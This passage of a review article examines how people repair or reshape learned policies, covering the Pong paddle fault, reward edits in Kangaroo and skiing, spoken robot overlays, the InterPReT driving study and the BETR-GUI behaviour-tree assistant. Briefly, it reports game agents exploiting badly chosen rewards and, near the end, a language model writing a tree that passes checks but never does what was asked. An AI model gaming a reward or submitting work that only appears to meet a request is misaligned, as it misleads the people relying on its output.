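Kohler and colleagues tested the edited program in the original game and in *LazyEnemy*, a version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. The program played as well as before in the original game, and its performance did not drop in LazyEnemy. This is better evidence than the Seaquest result because it covers both the old behaviour and a situation where the fault would matter. The edited program would play the same way with an invisible opponent, since it no longer uses the opponent's position.

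Still, the researchers did not compare the two programs rally by rally, so they could have missed side effects. They also already knew about the fault, because Delfosse was a joint first author of both papers. The experiment therefore tested whether a known fault was easy to repair, not whether someone would find it by reading the program.

### Hiding the enemy and training again

Delfosse and colleagues had repaired the fault differently, by removing the enemy paddle from the list of objects the agent could use and training a new agent. It played well both in the original game and in NoEnemy. Its average score in the original game was 17.5, compared with 17.2 for agents trained with the enemy among their inputs, although those agents cannot play when the opponent is invisible. A random player scored −20.7 and a human 14.6.

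For the retrained agent, the researchers also removed everything they considered unimportant for Pong, including colours and several relations between objects. This makes the process easier to automate and the tree easier to read, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the enemy.

Retraining can also deal with a badly chosen reward, like the one in Seaquest. In *Kangaroo*, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive child, but she can earn more points by punching monkeys on the bottom floor. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the child, and the retrained agent completed the level. In a skiing game, the researchers wanted the skier to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on the distance to the flags. The agent instead learned to stop between the flags and stay there, and it skied properly only after they added a reward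 for speed.

So a new reward can have side effects too, and each attempt to correct them requires another round of training, while a rule like the one in Seaquest takes effect immediately. But the learning algorithm can adjust the whole policy to a new reward, whereas the Seaquest edit left the submarine unable to defend itself as it surfaced.

The researchers made the edits, chose which inputs to remove, and wrote the additional rewards themselves, so neither the editing results nor the retraining results show what an outside user could do.

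### What a fair cost comparison would need

Kohler and colleagues point out that their repair took one simple change and no retraining, but both approaches had already required a long training run, as the table shows.

| | Editing the Pong program | Hiding the enemy and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | Train a neural network, then distil it within minutes | Train an agent for 7 hours 41 minutes |
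| The person's work | Replace one feature in one test | Remove the enemy and other inputs |
| After the change | No further training | Train a new agent for 5 hours 42 minutes |
| Modified game used as a test | LazyEnemy | NoEnemy |

The training times in the table come from Delfosse and colleagues, who used a desktop processor and one graphics card. Kohler and colleagues trained their Atari networks for 20 million steps on a computing cluster but do not report the hours. The edit avoided a second training run, which took Delfosse and colleagues nearly six hours, but the first run was still necessary.

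Computer time and human time should also be counted separately. A person can remove an input in a minute and do something else for six hours while the computer trains a new agent. Editing avoids that wait but takes the person's attention throughout. Neither team reports how long people spent on the repair or how many unsuccessful changes they tried.

A fair experiment would give both methods the same faulty policy and the same computer, and recruit people who did not already know the fault. It would measure how long they took to repair the policy so that it passed the same tests in the original game and its NoEnemy and LazyEnemy variants. It would also repeat the comparison with several trained networks, because one distilled program might use the enemy paddle in a single condition while another used it in ten.

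The size of the policy could determine which way of editing works better. Kohler and colleagues also show a set of SCoBots rules for Pong in which the enemy appears in dozens of conditions. Someone editing those rules by hand would have to decide what to do with each condition, while removing the enemy as an input would deal with all of them at once. The enemy would also stay hidden whenever someone retrained the agent, whereas distilling a new program would discard any edits made to the old one.

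### Tennis: two programs joined by one test

The change to Tennis was less like an ordinary edit. The game resembles Pong, but the players can move in both directions and switch sides. No INTERPRETER program with 16 to 64 nodes could match the neural network. The researchers noticed that the network's strategy had two parts, one for playing above the net and one for below it.

They distilled a separate 32-node program for each side and wrote a test that chooses between them by checking which player is lower on the screen. The combined program scored higher than a single program with either 32 or 64 nodes. Its two halves have 64 nodes in total, so the improvement did not come simply from making the program larger.

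The algorithm could have found the same test on its own, since the difference between the players' heights was among the features available to it. It probably missed it because it chooses each test for its immediate benefit, and knowing which side the player is on may be of little use until the rules for each side are in place. Kohler and colleagues mention this focus on immediate benefit as a general weakness of their tree-growing algorithm.

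The person's contribution was therefore to understand the game's structure and divide the problem accordingly. The researchers had to distil two new programs rather than just change a line in a finished one. They do not say whether the combined program matched the network, how it played as the players switched sides, or how long the work took. The paper includes the Seaquest and Pong programs but not the Tennis program, so readers cannot check how its two halves differ.

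### Nineteen people rated policies but did not edit them

Kohler and colleagues did involve other people in a separate study. They asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to look at four policies for Pong:

- a set of polynomial equations from a method called INSIGHT
- a long list of rules from SCoBots
- nine weighted logical rules from a method called NUDGE
- the short Python program from INTERPRETER

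Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on how well they could see which features mattered, how well they could follow its decisions, how much they trusted it and how easily they could correct it. The Python program received the highest ratings on all four questions. However, the form did not include a correction task, so the ratings for ease of correction are only predictions.

The form also told participants that they did not have to read the policies carefully and only needed to understand the principle behind each one. This favors a short program with familiar if-else statements over pages of rules or equations. The Python program was also easier to follow because the form labeled its actions "up" and "down", while the SCoBots rules used "left" and "right", with a note explaining that these meant down and up.

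The form showed participants the unedited Python program, which still relied on the enemy paddle. The researchers could have used it for an editing task by telling participants that the agent played badly when the opponent stopped moving, asking them to repair the program, and testing each repair in LazyEnemy. Instead, participants only rated the faulty program. They gave it the highest rating for trust, which the form described as being able to check that a policy chooses the right actions for the right reasons. It is unclear whether any of them noticed the problem.

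A study of this kind would also need participants who do not work in machine learning. Kohler and colleagues recommend including them and acknowledge that their own user study was limited. They presented the work at a 2024 workshop, and there does not seem to be a later version with an editing task.

### Placing rules on top of a robot's policy

An editor can change a robot's behavior without changing its learned policy. In *Interactive Policy Shaping for Human-Robot Collaboration with Transparent Matrix Overlays*, Brawer, Ghose and colleagues (2023) let a person use spoken commands to add if-then rules on top of a robot's policy while the robot is working. The policy still calculates how likely each action should be, and the rules adjust these probabilities before the robot acts.

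The rules, which the researchers call overlays, come in three types. The examples here are invented, but they fit the breakfast tasks in which the researchers demonstrated the method:

- A **prohibition** makes certain actions less likely. If the person says not to use milk, the robot stops fetching it.
- A **transfer** moves probability from one action to another. If the robot would fetch the oats with a probability of 60%, a transfer could give that 60% to telling the person where the oats are.
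- A **permission** makes certain actions more likely, for example any action that involves fruit.

Like the new rule in Seaquest, an overlay can override learned behaviour without anyone having to understand how the policy produces it, so the method is useful even when the policy is not readable. Overlays are also separate from the policy, so a person who wants milk again tomorrow can remove the rule and restore the old behaviour. An edit in the middle of a program is harder to undo without a copy of the original.

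Like other edits, overlays can use only what the robot can already recognise and do. The system converts commands that follow set templates into rules, so a request phrased differently may produce no rule.

Several overlays can apply at once, which makes the result harder to predict. One rule could transfer probability to an action that another rule prohibits, and the person would have to work out why the robot was hesitating or doing something else. It is not known whether ordinary users could do this. Brawer and colleagues ran their cooking tasks in simulation and on a physical robot, and describe them as a proof of concept. Their abstract mentions no outside participants and does not identify who gave the commands, so the demonstrations are evidence that spoken rules can redirect a learned policy, but not that people outside the research team can choose the right rules.

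## Laypeople reshaping a driving policy with instructions

*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) also let people change a policy in words, and its participants came from outside the research team. They taught a simulated racing car by writing instructions in plain English and driving the car themselves as a demonstration. A large language model (a program trained to produce text and code) turned the instructions into a new policy, and the system then used the demonstrations to set the numbers in that policy.

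The policy learns to copy a person's driving, without a reward, so this is imitation learning rather than reinforcement learning. Participants changed the policy through the language model and read a summary of the result in English, without seeing or editing the code.

### From a sentence to a brake pedal

The policy is a short program whose intermediate quantities have a meaning, such as "desired speed". In a minimal example from Zhu and colleagues, the program subtracts the car's current speed from a desired speed of 60. It presses the accelerator in proportion to the gap if the car is too slow, and presses the brake if the car is too fast. At a speed of 40, it sets the accelerator to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the brake to 0.

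A new instruction sets off five steps:

1. The language model lists the quantities that the policy needs, including some that the person only implied.
2. It describes the policy in an English paragraph and fills in what the person left out. For example, someone who writes that the car should stay in the middle of the road has not explained how to steer it there.
3. It plans how the quantities depend on each other, including whether a higher value of one should raise or lower another.
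4. It writes the program, with rough starting values for the adjustable numbers.
5. A training algorithm changes those numbers until the program drives as much like the person as possible.

In symbols, the last step looks for the numbers $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{(s,a)} \lVert a-\pi_\theta(s)\rVert^2,$$

where $s$ is a situation from the demonstrations, $a$ is how the person steered, accelerated and braked in it, and $\pi_\theta(s)$ is what the program would have done. If the person adds a demonstration but no instruction, only the last step runs.

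Zhu (2026), in *Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans*, prints some of the code that came out of participants' instructions. One person told the car to slow down at corners and "then drive at the previous speed". The language model translated this into a target speed $v^*$ and a rule for the brake:

$$v^* = \begin{cases} v_{\text{corner}} & \text{if there is a sharp corner ahead}\\ v_{\text{straight}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad \text{brake} = \max\,(0,\; k\,(v-v^*)).$$

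Here $v$ is the current speed, and the demonstrations determine the two target speeds and the braking strength $k$. As an invented example, suppose training sets the corner speed to 40 and $k$ to 0.02. A car approaching a sharp corner at 70 then brakes at 0.6, eases to 0.2 when it has slowed to 50, and stops braking at 40.

Another participant wrote "Brake proportional to speed when a curve with red and white barrier is ahead". The resulting line multiplies the current speed by an adjustable number and by the average of a sharp-corner marker over the track ahead. Because there is no target speed, this line on its own keeps braking until the car stops or the corner has passed. The two participants wanted much the same thing, but their instructions produce cars that behave differently in a long bend.

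The first translation also departs slightly from the instruction. These programs have no memory, as Zhu notes, so the car cannot return to its previous speed and instead accelerates to a standard speed for straights. The difference may not matter on this track, but the person would have to read the summary closely or watch the car carefully to notice it.

### Borrowing the word "border"

Some participants used terms from the English summary in their next instruction. In one summary, the car's desired speed was 25 near a sharp corner ("border=1") and 85 when no corner was near. The participant then asked for maximum speed if the road ahead was straight or "the corner is not sharp (border <0.4)". The new program sets the target speed to the maximum whenever the highest border value on the track ahead is below 0.4, and otherwise uses the usual calculation.

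Zhu and colleagues see this as evidence that the summary gives the user and the system a shared vocabulary, so that a person who cannot code can still control the policy's structure. The participant did add a precise condition to the program. But "border" is a yes/no marker (0 or 1) that the researchers supplied with the track data, so a threshold of 0.4 has the same effect as 0.1 or 0.9. The participant seems to have taken "border" for a scale of sharpness and may have believed that the car would now take gentle and medium corners differently.

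The word worked partly because it was in the researchers' list of inputs, which the language model receives every time. The model also gets the full list of instructions and an example from a different task, a lunar landing, and writes the whole policy again. It does not receive its previous program, so a name it made up for one version might mean nothing in the next.

Rewriting the whole program also makes an instruction a less contained edit than adding one rule to the Seaquest program. A new sentence about corners could change how the next program steers on a straight. People could disable an instruction or demonstration and restore it later, so they could easily withdraw a change they regretted, but they weren't guaranteed to get the identical program back.

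Zhu and colleagues do not report how the car drove before and after the border instruction. They did run every policy trained by participants who used instructions, always on the familiar track. Average speed rose by about 1.2 units with each new policy (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.0). This average includes changes to demonstrations as well as instructions, and it does not show how often a new instruction made the driving worse. The researchers do not report the speed increase for participants who only gave demonstrations, who may have improved just as fast.

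### Two ways to teach the car

The experiment had two groups of 17 people. The instruction group used the full system. The comparison group gave only demonstrations, which trained a small neural network with about 4,900 weights. Of the 34 participants, 29 reported minimal or no experience developing AI algorithms.

Participants first practised with a gamepad until they had driven three good laps in a row or used up 20 attempts. They then taught the car on one fixed track, where they could start it anywhere and at any speed. They could give as many demonstrations and train as many policies as they liked. Some people who could not reliably finish a lap demonstrated the track in separate pieces. Everyone had to test the car at least four times before stopping, and a bonus of up to $5 depended on how fast the final policy drove.

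The score was average speed, the amount of track the car covered divided by the time it took, with a limit of 1,000 time steps (40 seconds). It rewards progress but barely reflects how the car drives. A car that speeds halfway round and gets stuck in the grass can score the same as one that drives slowly and safely to the halfway point.

Four people in the comparison group played video games at least every other day, and nobody in the instruction group did. If this affected the results, it probably helped the comparison group, since experienced players should give better demonstrations.

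Zhu and colleagues also excluded one person whose policy scored 7.3, worse than a car that only steered left. They do not say which group this person was in, but including the score would have lowered that group's average on the familiar track by about 2.4 units.

### Less driving, but not clearly less time

On the familiar track, the instruction group's policies averaged a speed of 51.5 and the comparison group's averaged 49.6, but the difference was not significant. The instruction group reached this speed with less demonstration data, an average of 5,455 compared with 9,699 (p = 0.020).

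These figures, which Zhu and colleagues call the number of demonstrations, are probably counts of time steps, each with one situation and one action. Nobody could have driven thousands of laps in half an hour. At 25 steps per second, the instruction group would have recorded about 3.6 minutes of driving and the comparison group about 6.5 minutes.

The researchers conclude that their method needs fewer demonstrations, but participants decided when to stop. The instruction group had something else to do besides driving, while the comparison group could only add more laps. Perhaps the network would have driven just as well after 3.6 minutes of data. Training it on progressively smaller parts of each person's demonstrations would have tested this.

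The instruction group drove less, but its sessions were not shorter. They averaged 35.9 minutes, compared with 28.5 for the comparison group (p = 0.110). The difference is not significant, but that does not show the times were equal. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages and standard deviations ranges from about 2 minutes faster to nearly 17 minutes slower for the instruction group.

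Participants may have spent much of any extra time waiting. The language model took three to seven minutes for each new structure, and training took about three minutes more. Writing was quick by comparison, since each person's instructions averaged only 55 tokens (words or parts of words). A faster language model would shorten the wait without other changes to the method.

Both groups rated the system as equally easy to use, at 27.8 on the researchers' usability measure.

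### New tracks, awkward starts and noisy controls

Zhu and colleagues tested each person's final policy on ten new tracks with 47 different starts each, from 46 difficult starting positions on the familiar track, and with two levels of random noise in the controls. Neither the Overcooked experiment nor the Atari edits had a held-out test this broad.

| Test | Instruction group's lead in average speed | 95% confidence interval |
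|---|---|---|
| Familiar track, normal start | 1.9 | −6.3 to 10.1 |
| Ten new tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Familiar track, difficult starts | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Familiar track, noisy controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

The interval in the first row is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations; the researchers reported the others. All three leads in the held-out tests remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The leads are substantial compared with average speeds of around 50 on the familiar track, but the lower ends of the intervals are close to zero, as expected with 17 people per group.

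The first row of the table is too uncertain to show that the two methods are equally good on the familiar track and that instructions help only on new ones. The researchers did test for equivalence on the familiar track, but they counted any difference of less than 9 units as equivalent. By that standard, the lead of 8.1 on the new tracks would also be small enough to ignore.

The network imitated people much more accurately than the instruction group's programs did, but it drove worse in new conditions. Its average squared error on the demonstrations could fall to about 0.001, while the programs typically stayed around 0.02. The network had enough weights to copy a person's hesitations and corrections on one track. The programs had too few adjustable numbers to copy these details, which seems to have helped them when the road changed.

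Participants did not recognize where the instruction group's policies were better. On the familiar track, where actual speeds were similar, that group rated its policies higher (5.4 against 4.3, p = 0.039). On new tracks, where its policies were better, expectations did not differ significantly (4.5 against 3.9). This is understandable because nobody had seen their car on a new track before answering, but an owner in the same position would not know how far to trust the car on an unfamiliar road.

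### Was it the instructions or the program?

Any of several differences between the groups could explain the instruction group's better results on new tracks. Only that group could put its knowledge into words, and only its policies were structured programs. The language model also contributed its own knowledge of driving and sensible starting values for the programs' numbers, while the network started from random weights.

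Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the causes by training two more kinds of policy on the instruction group's data. For the first, the language model wrote a program without seeing the instructions. For the second, the language model used the instructions only to calculate useful features, and a neural network learned to drive from those features.

| | Structured program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
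| **With the person's instructions** | the full system, used by 17 people | features from the instructions, trained afterwards on the same 17 people's data |
| **Without instructions** | written by the language model alone, trained afterwards on the same 17 people's data | the comparison group, 17 different people |

The full system scored significantly higher than both alternatives in every condition. Its lead over the program without instructions suggests that people's instructions contributed something the language model's general knowledge of driving did not. Its lead over the network with features from the instructions suggests that the policy's structure also mattered.

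These comparisons are useful, but they favour the full system. People had watched its policies drive and chosen their next demonstrations and instructions to correct what they saw. The alternatives were trained on teaching designed for the full system. If someone had been teaching the program without instructions, they might have noticed that it cut corners, for example, and demonstrated wider turns.

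The study lacks an ordinary neural network trained on the instruction group's demonstrations. As a result, the two halves of the table's bottom row come from different people with different amounts of data, and there is no way to tell how much of the 8-unit lead on new tracks is due to the instructions, the program or the demonstrations.

An earlier experiment in Zhu's thesis did give both kinds of policy the same demonstrations. In the lunar-landing task, the demonstrations came from a ready-made landing program, and a researcher described its strategy in detail. The language model turned this description into a policy with 15 adjustable numbers. It landed successfully at least 20% more often than a neural network of about the same size, and at least 7% more often than one 25 times larger. Having few adjustable numbers therefore does not by itself explain the policy's higher success rate.

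For the car, one researcher gave both the demonstrations and the advice. Part of the advice was that steering should fade as the car approaches top speed. The language model wrote this as

$$\text{steering} = w \times (\text{target heading} - \text{current heading}) \times (1-\text{speed}),$$

with speed on a scale from 0 to 1. At 90% of top speed, the car therefore steers a tenth as hard as it would from a standstill. The network had to infer this from the demonstrations, and after two of them it sometimes steered too sharply and spun off the track.

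The network still had no access to the advice, so this experiment does not separate the effect of instructions from that of structure either. It does show that the language model translated an expert's detailed instructions into code about as well as a researcher did. The researcher's programs, written from the same descriptions, landed successfully 88% of the time, against 89% for the language model's, and scores with the car were nearly identical. Laypeople's instructions are much shorter, though, and leave far more for the language model to fill in.

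### Changes that an instruction could not make

Participants could not use instructions to make the car go faster than it did in the demonstrations. Instructions determine which quantities the policy uses and how they combine, but the numbers come from the person's own driving. If someone writes "go fast" and then drives slowly, the policy uses that slow speed as "fast".

Training may change even an exact number given in an instruction. One participant wrote "Desired speed is 70". The researchers' standing prompt requires the language model to make numbers adjustable, except simple constants such as 0 and 1, so 70 may have become a starting value that training then changed. By contrast, an editor who sets the battery threshold to 25% in the warehouse example can count on it staying there. The participant who asked for maximum speed on straights did get a fixed target, because the maximum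 is 1 on the program's scale, but training could still change how hard the car accelerated towards it.

Training can also reverse a rule's intended effect. In a pilot test, the language model added a link between how fast the car was rotating and how it steered, which was meant to steady the car by steering against the rotation. But in the demonstrations, people going round a bend steered in the same direction as the car was turning, so training gave the link the opposite sign and the car wobbled more.

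To repair this, a participant would have to see the wobble, suspect the link, and find words that lead to a different program. The summary is of limited help because the language model writes it before training sets the numbers. A participant can learn from it that steering depends on rotation, but not that the dependence now has the wrong sign. Zhu concludes that the person teaching the car has to watch closely and reason about the cause of bad driving, which is a lot to ask of the laypeople the system is meant for. He suggests feeding the trained car's behaviour back to the language model so it can write a better structure.

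### Starting reinforcement learning from people's rules

Two earlier projects combined people's rules with reinforcement learning. People supplied an initial policy and the algorithm then improved it, the reverse of the order in Overcooked.

*Neural-encoding Human Experts' Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (Silva and Gombolay, 2019) introduced ProLoNets, which build a person's rules directly into a neural network. Each rule becomes a gradual test, like those in the Overcooked tree during training. Suppose the rule is that a lander tilting by more than 10 degrees should fire a side engine. The network starts with a test with all its weight on the tilt, a threshold of 10 degrees, and a leaf that favours the side engine. Reinforcement learning might then lower the threshold to 6 degrees or give some weight to the speed of rotation.

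The network can also add new tests, so a short list of rules does not limit it permanently. Silva and Gombolay report that adding tests doubled the average reward in the lunar-landing task, and that the method worked with untrained participants in a wildfire simulation. But the person's rules are only a starting point, and nothing in this kind of training protects a safety rule if breaking it earns more reward.

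In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) let people describe a policy in ordinary language, because writing out a full set of rules is hard work. They first collected 400 examples online, half for a taxi that chooses where to find passengers and half for a car on a highway. Each contributor built a small decision tree from a fixed list of tests and actions, then described it in words. The researchers trained a model on these pairs to turn descriptions into trees. It reproduced the tree exactly for 87% of taxi descriptions and 81% of highway descriptions.

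Real users might get worse results, because the contributors had just built the tree they were describing and their sentences tended to follow its structure. The researchers also kept only accurate descriptions. In one of the model's mistakes, a person wanted the taxi to drive to the city, but the model had it check the waiting time in the village first. The policy was still sensible, so an error like this is easy to miss.

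Tambwekar and colleagues then used trees made from the descriptions as starting points for reinforcement learning. The best tree started with a higher reward and reached a higher maximum than a randomly initialised tree or a neural network. They chose it from 15 to 25 trees, so the result reflects a good description rather than a typical one. The people who wrote the descriptions had seen only pictures and an explanation of the task, and they did not revise their policies after training.

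### Better predictions with trees, but a preference for text

The same project included a study with 231 people, none of whom edited anything. Participants watched short clips of the highway car and predicted what it would do next, first without help and then with an explanation of its policy. The explanation was a decision tree, a program, a written description, or a simplified description with indented lines, depending on the participant's group.

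People who saw the tree predicted significantly more actions correctly than people who read either description. But participants rated the simplified description as more useful than the tree or the program. One person who received the program called it "functionally useless" for the task.

Participants who knew little about computer science improved their prediction scores more with the simplified text than with the tree or the program, while those with more experience leaned towards trees and programs. This gives some support to Paleja and colleagues' suggestion that plain language might suit some people better than a tree editor.

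The study tested only reading, however. Tambwekar and colleagues assumed that people would rather describe a policy than build a tree on screen, and left the comparison for future work. The racing experiment did not compare the two either, because its comparison group could not edit a policy directly.

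## Editing robot behaviour trees with an AI assistant

In *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026) tested BETR-GUI, a program that combines a tree editor, plain-language instructions and an assistant that suggests complete trees. Sixty people used it to program a simulated robot.

These behaviour trees are robot programs that people build by hand or with software that plans the robot's actions. Unlike the partner's tree in Overcooked, they do not come from reinforcement learning.

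### How a behaviour tree runs

The leaves of a behaviour tree are conditions and actions. A condition checks something, such as whether the gripper is empty, and returns success or failure. An action makes the robot do something and returns "running" while the robot is busy, then success or failure.

The nodes above the leaves set the order in which the leaves run. A *sequence* goes through its branches one by one and stops at the first that fails or is still running. A *fallback* also goes through its branches in order, but stops at the first that succeeds or is still running, so each later branch is a backup for the ones before it. The program starts again from the top of the tree at a regular rate, for example 60 times a second, and each pass is called a tick.

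The small tree below is for putting a blue cube on a green one. It is simplified from an example in *Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation* (Styrud, Iovino and colleagues, 2024). Questions are conditions and commands are actions.

- Fallback
  - Is the blue cube on the green cube?
  - Sequence
    - Fallback
      - Is the robot holding the blue cube?
      - Sequence
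        - Is the gripper empty?
        - Grasp the blue cube.
    - Place the blue cube on the green cube.

At the first tick, the blue cube is not on the green one, so the program moves on to the sequence. The robot isn't holding the blue cube and its gripper is empty, so it starts to grasp. Once it has the cube, the next tick skips the grasping branch and reaches the placing action. When the blue cube is on the green one, the first condition succeeds and so does the whole tree. If someone then knocks the cube off, the condition fails at the next tick and the robot starts over.

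### One edit that needs another

Suppose a red cube is sitting on the blue one. The robot can't grasp the blue cube, so the tree fails. An editor could add this branch just before "Is the gripper empty?":

- Fallback
  - Is the top of the blue cube clear?
  - Pick up the red cube.

This is not enough, because once the robot lifts the red cube, the blue cube is clear but the gripper is full. The next condition, "Is the gripper empty?", fails, and the tree ends with the red cube in the air. The editor also has to turn that condition into a fallback whose backup is to put down whatever the robot is holding.

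In the 2024 example, software made both changes. After the failed grasp, a language model suggested the missing condition, and a planner built the branches. Styrud and colleagues tested the language model, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, on ten scenarios with missing conditions. It found the right conditions in all ten runs of every scenario. A person editing by hand would have to foresee the problem with the full gripper or notice it in a simulation.

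Edits to a learned tree policy can go wrong in the same way, but finding the fault may be harder. The planner added every node in the cube example to satisfy a particular condition, so each node's purpose is obvious, unlike that of some tests in the Seaquest program. Experiments with behaviour trees are therefore more informative about making changes and judging suggestions than about diagnosing a learned policy.

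### An assistant that proposes whole trees

In BETR-GUI, the user starts by describing the goal. They can drag conditions into place or type a sentence, which GPT-4 turns into conditions. The assistant then builds a tree:

1. A planner works backwards from the goal. For each condition that is not yet true, it finds an action that would make it true, then checks what that action needs.
2. If the planner gets stuck, GPT-4 suggests a missing condition and the planner tries again.
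3. An optimisation algorithm tries to improve the tree while the user carries on working.

The user can choose between two kinds of optimisation. Genetic programming makes random changes to a group of trees, swaps branches between them and keeps those that score well. Bayesian optimisation adjusts numbers in a tree without changing its structure, such as how far from the plate the robot puts the fork. It uses the results so far to choose which values to try next.

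The user sees the assistant's best tree beside their own, along with its score and whether it achieves the goal. They can load the assistant's tree, change it, simulate it or ignore it. They can also send the assistant their own tree as a new starting point, and lock nodes that the assistant must not change.

### Sixty people, three tasks and one score

Most participants were engineering or computer science students or professional software developers. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average familiarity was 3.9 with programming but only 2.1 with behaviour trees. They watched a five-minute video, received a one-page summary and practised for five minutes.

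They then had 15 minutes for each of three tasks:

- build a tower of three cubes and put a fourth in a bowl
- lay a table with a plate, knife, fork and glass
- sort three pieces of rubbish into the right bins

A good tree for one of these tasks has about 15 nodes. The simulation contained no random events, because early trials suggested that people could not learn to handle them in the time available.

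Each participant used the full program for one task, a manual version without the assistant for another, and one of four reduced versions for the remaining task. Each reduced version lacked one part of the assistant and had 15 users. The researchers balanced the order of tasks and versions across participants.

The score adds up penalties at every tick:

$$S = S_{\text{goal}} + S_{\text{tree}} + S_{\text{energy}}.$$

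The goal term depends on how far each object is from its intended position and angle. The tree term penalises large or deep trees, failed actions and running out of time. The energy term penalises movement, and the penalty for moving the robot's base is ten times the penalty for moving its arm the same distance.

Styrud and colleagues rescaled the results so that 0 is the score of a two-node tree that fails immediately and 100 is the best score any participant achieved. A score of 90 therefore doesn't mean that 90% of trees worked. A tree that completes the whole task can still lose points because it is too big or makes the robot drive too far.

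### Full assistance against reduced versions

The table shows the average of people's highest scores with each version, and their usability ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Users | Average score | Standard deviation | Usability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full assistant | 60 | 91.1 | 9.1 | 69.2 |
| Without Bayesian optimisation | 15 | 90.4 | 13.9 | 75.2 |
| Without genetic programming | 15 | 82.0 | 19.4 | 69.3 |
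| Without the planner | 15 | 43.4 | 22.0 | 51.5 |
| Without the language model | 15 | 39.9 | 27.9 | 51.8 |
| Manual editing only | 60 | 30.2 | 35.1 | 59.3 |

After adjusting for task order and experience, the researchers estimated that the full assistant raised scores by 61 points compared with manual editing (p < 0.001). Removing the language model lowered scores by 52 points, and removing the planner lowered them by 48 (p < 0.001 for both). With either part removed, people did not score significantly higher than with no assistant.

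The planner and the language model depend on each other. The planner gets stuck if it isn't given a missing condition, and identifying that condition is of little use without a planner to build the branch. In versions that lacked either one, the assistant's first suggestions completed none of a task's three parts.

The two optimisation methods made no significant difference. The version without genetic programming scored about 8.5 points lower than the full assistant, but with 15 users a gap of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.807). The methods also had little time to run, whereas in practice someone could leave them running overnight.

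The 61-point gain shows how much an assistant helps people produce a tree within 15 minutes. It is weak evidence of how much the assistant helps with editing, because the assistant's first tree often completed most of the task before anyone changed it.

Scores also rose with experience, by about 7 points with each successive task and by 4 points for each extra point of familiarity with behaviour trees. One participant wrote, "Hard to grasp how BT works". Other ways of drawing a robot program may be no harder to learn. *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines* (Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues, 2025) compared behaviour trees with state machines, which show a program as a set of states and the transitions between them. Participants rated the two about equally easy to understand and gave state machines slightly higher usability ratings.

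### Person and assistant against the assistant alone

To find out what people added, Styrud and colleagues also ran the assistant without them. They gave it the final goal from each of the 60 sessions with the full version, and a time limit of 15 minutes minus the time the person had spent on the goal. They ran each goal five times, for 300 runs in total.

The assistant alone averaged 88.1, compared with 91.1 for people working with it. The 3.1-point difference is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.8), but the assistant alone scored about 58 points more than people working by hand. The result supports the claim that people's work after setting the goal improved the average score slightly, which is more modest than the researchers' conclusion that people still play an important role in designing the tree.

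People set the goal in both conditions, which is an important part of the work. If someone had asked for the fork on the wrong side of the plate, the assistant would have built a tree that put it there. The experiment does not measure how well the assistant would do with only the original task description.

It is also unclear how people gained the extra three points. They might have repaired a mistake in a suggested tree, chosen a better starting point for the optimisation, or built their own tree that scored higher than the suggested one. They might also have removed extra nodes or unnecessary driving, which the score penalises, from a tree that already worked. The paper does not report how many trees completed their task, so the gain could have come from fixing a few failed trees or from making small improvements to many.

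BETR-GUI recorded participants' actions, with times and scores. Of these actions, the paper reports only node locking, which people used in 74 of the 120 sessions with an assistant. The researchers could use the rest of the record to compare each suggestion with the tree the person made from it, and count how many changes raised the score and how many lowered it.

Such a count might show that some people made the result worse. In some sessions with the full version, participants refused to load a suggested tree that solved the task, saying they could do better, and then failed to find any solution. Others had good reason to be wary, since the versions without a planner or a language model often gave poor suggestions. One participant wrote: "When AI gives a bad advice, you don't trust it again." The average lead of three points includes both people who improved on the assistant's tree and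 people who would have done better to accept it.

### Would people still add something with a stronger model?

GPT-4 was released in March 2023, almost three years before the BETR-GUI paper. Newer models can write behaviour trees with no planner and no human editing. In *BTGenBot-2* (2026), commercial models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded around 80% of the time when the prompt contained an example. A small model trained specifically to write behaviour trees reached 98% with an example and two automatic error checks.

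Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026), in *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 write behaviour trees using a list of the robot's skills and a set of templates for common tasks. A typical request was to search the pantry, then the fridge, for bread and pick it up. The robot's software checked each tree and sent back error messages if it used skills that were not permitted. In simulation, the trees completed 58 of 60 standard tasks and 48 of 50 tasks with more varied wording. Without the templates, the totals were 56 and 45.

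These success rates are not comparable with the BETR-GUI scores. The robot's skills handled exact positions, whereas people using BETR-GUI sometimes had to set them. The tests also counted only whether the robot completed the task, so an unnecessarily large tree was not penalised. Still, a three-point lead over an assistant built on GPT-4 may well disappear with a model that makes fewer mistakes. More time for the optimisation might also close the gap. People might also do better with a stronger assistant, because they could spend their time on smaller problems or trust its suggestions more.

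People may still need to check that the tree does what they asked. Salfity and colleagues gave the system ten requests the robot could not carry out, and in simulation Sonnet 4.6 refused only seven of them. When one of the tested models did not refuse, it usually wrote a valid tree for a similar task. Asked to call the lift, one model wrote a tree that sent the robot to a location and made it wait. The software's checks would pass this tree because it uses only permitted skills, but a person reading it could see that it never calls the lift.

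### CoSTAR: deleting a tree instead of adapting it

Two older experiments tested more directly whether people can change an existing behaviour tree. Both used CoSTAR, a drag-and-drop editor for robot arms. Participants moved the arm by hand to teach it positions, then arranged the movements in a tree.

*User Experience of the CoSTAR System for Instruction of Collaborative Robots* (Paxton, Jonathan and colleagues, 2017) began with a pilot study of five technically trained students. In the first task, the robot had to move two blocks from right to left. In the second, one block was in a new place and an obstacle was closer. For the second task, participants received a working solution to the first, which would already move one of the two blocks.

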